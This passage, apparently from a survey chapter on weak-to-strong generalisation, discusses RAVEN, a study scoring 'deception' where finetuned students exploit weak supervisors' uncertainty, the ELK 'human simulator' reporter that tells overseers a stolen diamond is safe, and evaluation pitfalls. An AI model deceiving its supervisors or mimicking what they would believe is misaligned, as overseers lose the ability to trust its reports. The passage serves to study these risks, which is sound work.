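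Learning the weights creates a new risk of confirmation bias. The student can lower its loss by relying on whichever supervisor is closest to its own early guesses, even if those guesses are poor. RAVEN therefore begins with equal weights and trains only on examples where all the supervisors agree. It then uses all the examples and lets the weights change. The table shows average accuracy on wildlife photographs, tissue slides and satellite images.

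| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 45.6 |
| Student, naive finetuning on one supervisor's labels | 46.8 |
| Student, three supervisors with equal weights | 49.7 |
| Student, agreed examples first, weights learned throughout | 50.9 |
| Student, full RAVEN method | 52.0 |
| Student trained on true labels | 84.1 |

RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the supervisor that was most accurate on the new data, without using any true labels. Even so, the student gained only about 6 of a possible 38 points. The method also needs supervisors that make different mistakes. If they all share an error, the student will learn it from the examples on which they agree.

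A student can still outperform its supervisor on unfamiliar data. Naive finetuning produced a small or moderate gain in all five of the researchers' text classification tests on such data. It also helped when a supervisor trained to recognise helpful replies had to judge which replies were harmless. A GPT-4o judge preferred the naively finetuned student's replies 61.4% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the supervisor and 64.0% for a student trained with RAVEN.

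### Students with a second aim

A student may also disagree with its supervisor because it has learned to pursue a different aim. Developers usually want an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, and these aims sometimes conflict. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked which answers about harmlessness a student gets wrong when a second aim conflicts with harmlessness.

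Smaller models taught larger ones to pick the less harmful of two replies. Each student trained once on the weak labels alone and again with a conflicting aim added. In the *explicit* version, an extra loss term rewarded the student for choosing the harmful reply whenever it already favoured that reply. In the *implicit* version, the student also trained on 4,000 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful reply.

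The researchers counted a model as knowing an answer if, after training on true labels, it gave that answer a probability of at least 75%. They counted a student's error as new if the student got the question right without the second aim and wrong with it. Their *deception score* is the share of new errors that fall on questions the strong model knows and the supervisor doesn't. If the second aim causes 100 new errors and 40 are of this kind, the score is 0.4.

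When the students were reward models, every score was about 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the smallest supervisor. Scores were higher with more capable students and lower with more capable supervisors. A developer relying on the supervisor would be least likely to notice these errors.

The word "deception" suggests that the student detects what its supervisor doesn't know and takes advantage of it. The explicit experiment can be explained more simply. Let *w* be the probability that the weak label gives to the harmless reply, and *s* the student's probability for the same reply. For a student that leans towards the harmful reply, the loss is

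$$\mathrm{CE}(w,s) + 0.5\,\mathrm{CE}(0,s)$$

which is lowest at *s* = *w*/1.5. The student therefore stays on the harmful side of 0.5 whenever *w* is below 0.75, and this is also the cut-off below which the supervisor counts as not knowing the answer. The loss itself concentrates the errors where the supervisor is unsure, whether or not the student can detect this. The researchers found similar patterns with other cut-offs, as we would expect, because a less confident label always offers less resistance to the extra term.

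The implicit experiment is more informative because nothing in it directly rewards harmful choices. But a second aim has the most influence where the first gives the least guidance, which again is where the supervisor is unsure or wrong. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when students saw only which reply the supervisor preferred, without probabilities, and when the researchers kept only the weak labels that were both correct and confident. They suggest that students might infer the supervisor's limits from the selection of examples. Alternatively, leaving out the doubtful examples may have left the students with no guidance about harmlessness on such questions.

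The score rises with more capable students partly because they can answer more questions that their supervisor can't. But in the case the researchers examined, the score grew faster than the share of such questions. They conclude that stronger students are probably more prone to deceive, although the extra loss term and the uneven guidance could also contribute to the rise. Using an intermediate model between supervisor and student lowered the score somewhat.

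Burns and colleagues assume that pretrained models will be highly intelligent but won't have long-term goals, and so won't set out to deceive. That assumption doesn't answer the worry here, because the second aim in these experiments came from finetuning. A loss that rewards the student's confidence would reinforce the errors that aim causes as readily as useful corrections.

### Fairness, robustness and privacy

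Developers may also want a student to keep properties of its supervisor that a test of accuracy doesn't measure. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, studied four of them, mainly with supervisors of 14 million parameters and students of 410 million:

- Fairness: how similar the shares of men and women are for whom a model predicts an income above $50,000
- Robustness to style: accuracy in judging the sentiment of rewritten sentences, some with Shakespearean wording
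- Robustness to attack: accuracy on text that someone has altered to cause mistakes
- Privacy: how little a model reproduces of the emails it trained on when given their opening words

For each property, the researchers compared ordinary training with training that also promoted that property, in the supervisor alone or in both supervisor and student. The table shows whether the student did better than its supervisor on each one.

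| Property | Ordinary training | Supervisor trained for it | Both trained for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | No | No | Yes |
| Robustness to style | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness to attack | Yes | No | Yes |
| Privacy | No | No | No |

Special training raised the supervisor's accuracy under attack from 71% to 78%, but a student that learned only from the supervisor's labels gained just part of that improvement.

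Privacy was the clearest failure. With ordinary training, the student reproduced 45% of the text tested and its supervisor 18%. When both models had privacy training, the student reproduced 26% and the supervisor 14%. The student was revealing emails from its own training set, which the supervisor's privacy training had never covered. Learning from the supervisor how to continue an email doesn't stop a student from memorising the emails it trains on, and larger models tend to memorise more.

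These results don't show that encouraging disagreement damages such properties. When both models were trained specifically for these properties, students trained with the confidence loss were fairer and more robust to attack than naively finetuned ones. The students needed their own training for each property, which lowered accuracy by at most 1.5% for fairness and robustness to attack. However, the models were very small, and the gain in robustness to attack disappeared when Pawelczyk and colleagues used a supervisor with 70 million parameters.

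### Students that can predict their supervisor

A more capable student could have the opposite problem and repeat its supervisor's errors even where it knows enough to correct them. Christiano and colleagues describe such a student, the "human simulator", in their example of an AI system guarding a diamond.

Suppose a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a false picture. The *reporter*, the part of the system that answers questions, reports the theft if it is a direct translator. If it is a human simulator, it reports that the diamond is safe, because a person watching the video would think so.

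Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator, and the effect can be large. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, and the simulator predicts every one of these mistakes, while the translator can only treat them as random. Each label is then evidence for the simulator, worth on average

$$-0.05\log_2 0.05 - 0.95\log_2 0.95 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

where each bit doubles the odds. After 1,000 labels, the total is about 286 bits. For the translator to remain more probable, pretraining would have to have favoured it by a factor of more than 2<sup>286</sup>. Finetuning doesn't weigh evidence this exactly, and people's mistakes are only partly predictable, so the real effect should be smaller. But it grows with every label.

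Burns and colleagues' own experiments have a related weakness, which they call *imitation saliency*. Their students had little practice at predicting their supervisors' errors. If two students were equally good at a task, the researchers would expect the one that was better at predicting its supervisor's labels to generalise less well. They suggest testing this with human supervisors, for instance by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models.

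Larger students copied fewer errors in the OpenAI study, which is evidence against the worry, but the trend might not continue. A student can know every idea its supervisor uses and still be unable to imitate it. Suppose a supervisor believes that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, and labels each toss with a separate random sample from this belief. The labels will look like tosses of a fair coin. A student that knows only the supervisor's two hypotheses can't fit these labels, but one that also has the idea of a fair coin can. Similarly, a computer needs to be much more powerful than an old games console to emulate it exactly. Copying might therefore become easier again once the gap between student and supervisor is large enough, though the OpenAI study found no such reversal, even across its largest gaps.

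One possible remedy is to limit the weak labels' total influence by giving each new label less weight than the last. In the calculation above, this would stop the evidence for the simulator from growing, but it would also stop the useful evidence about the task from growing. Someone would also have to decide where to set the limit.

Developers could also try to penalise simulation directly. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more on the system's internal state. A human simulator uses only what a person could observe, so it should score poorly. But a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation consistent with the video, then describe it. Its answers would vary more without being more honest. Any training rule that rewards disagreement regardless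 of which questions the student disagrees on has the same weakness.

### Choosing settings without true labels

How far a student should depart from its supervisor depends on how often the student is right when the two disagree. Measuring this requires the true answers, which published studies have often used to choose their settings.

Burns and colleagues, Shi and colleagues and the Claude agents all used true labels to compare versions of their methods. Burns and colleagues also used them to balance the two classes in each dataset. This suited their confidence loss, which splits every batch in half. In their self-training study, Arazo and colleagues compared settings using 5,000 labelled validation images, although some of their classifiers had only 500 labelled images to learn from. They took their final test results from the best pass through the data.

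Choosing the best of several noisy results exaggerates the gain. Suppose ten settings all have a true accuracy of 75%, and a researcher tests each on a different set of 500 questions. On average, the best will appear about 3 points better than it is. Using the same questions for every setting reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. Many differences between loss functions in this field are smaller than 3 points.

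Tuning a method with true labels also hides the cases in which it does harm. A method might raise accuracy by 10 points on half of all tasks and lower it by 10 on the rest, for an average effect of zero. Researchers who use true labels to turn it off wherever it hurts will report an average gain of 5 points. A developer without true labels can't tell where to turn it off, and could lose 10 points on the task they care about.

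The OpenAI team tested the confidence loss on held-out tasks, but this was only a partial check because the held-out datasets were much like the ones used for tuning. Later researchers found that the same loss could harm students on unfamiliar images, preference data and generated text.

A small number of true labels would help most on the questions where student and supervisor disagree. On a two-class task, the other questions don't affect which model is more accurate. If the models disagree on 20% of questions and the student is right on 60% of those, it is 4 points more accurate than its supervisor. With true labels for 50 of the disagreements, the standard error on that 60% is about 7 points, too large to rule out an even split. With 200, it is about 3.5 points, and the student's advantage would be fairly clear. A random sample of 200 questions would contain only about 40 disagreements.

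Nobody can supply even these labels for tasks beyond human judgement. Burns and colleagues suggest looking for signs of success that need no labels, such as whether a model's answers are consistent. A consistency check could expose a confused student, but it would miss a human simulator that reproduced a coherent set of mistaken beliefs.
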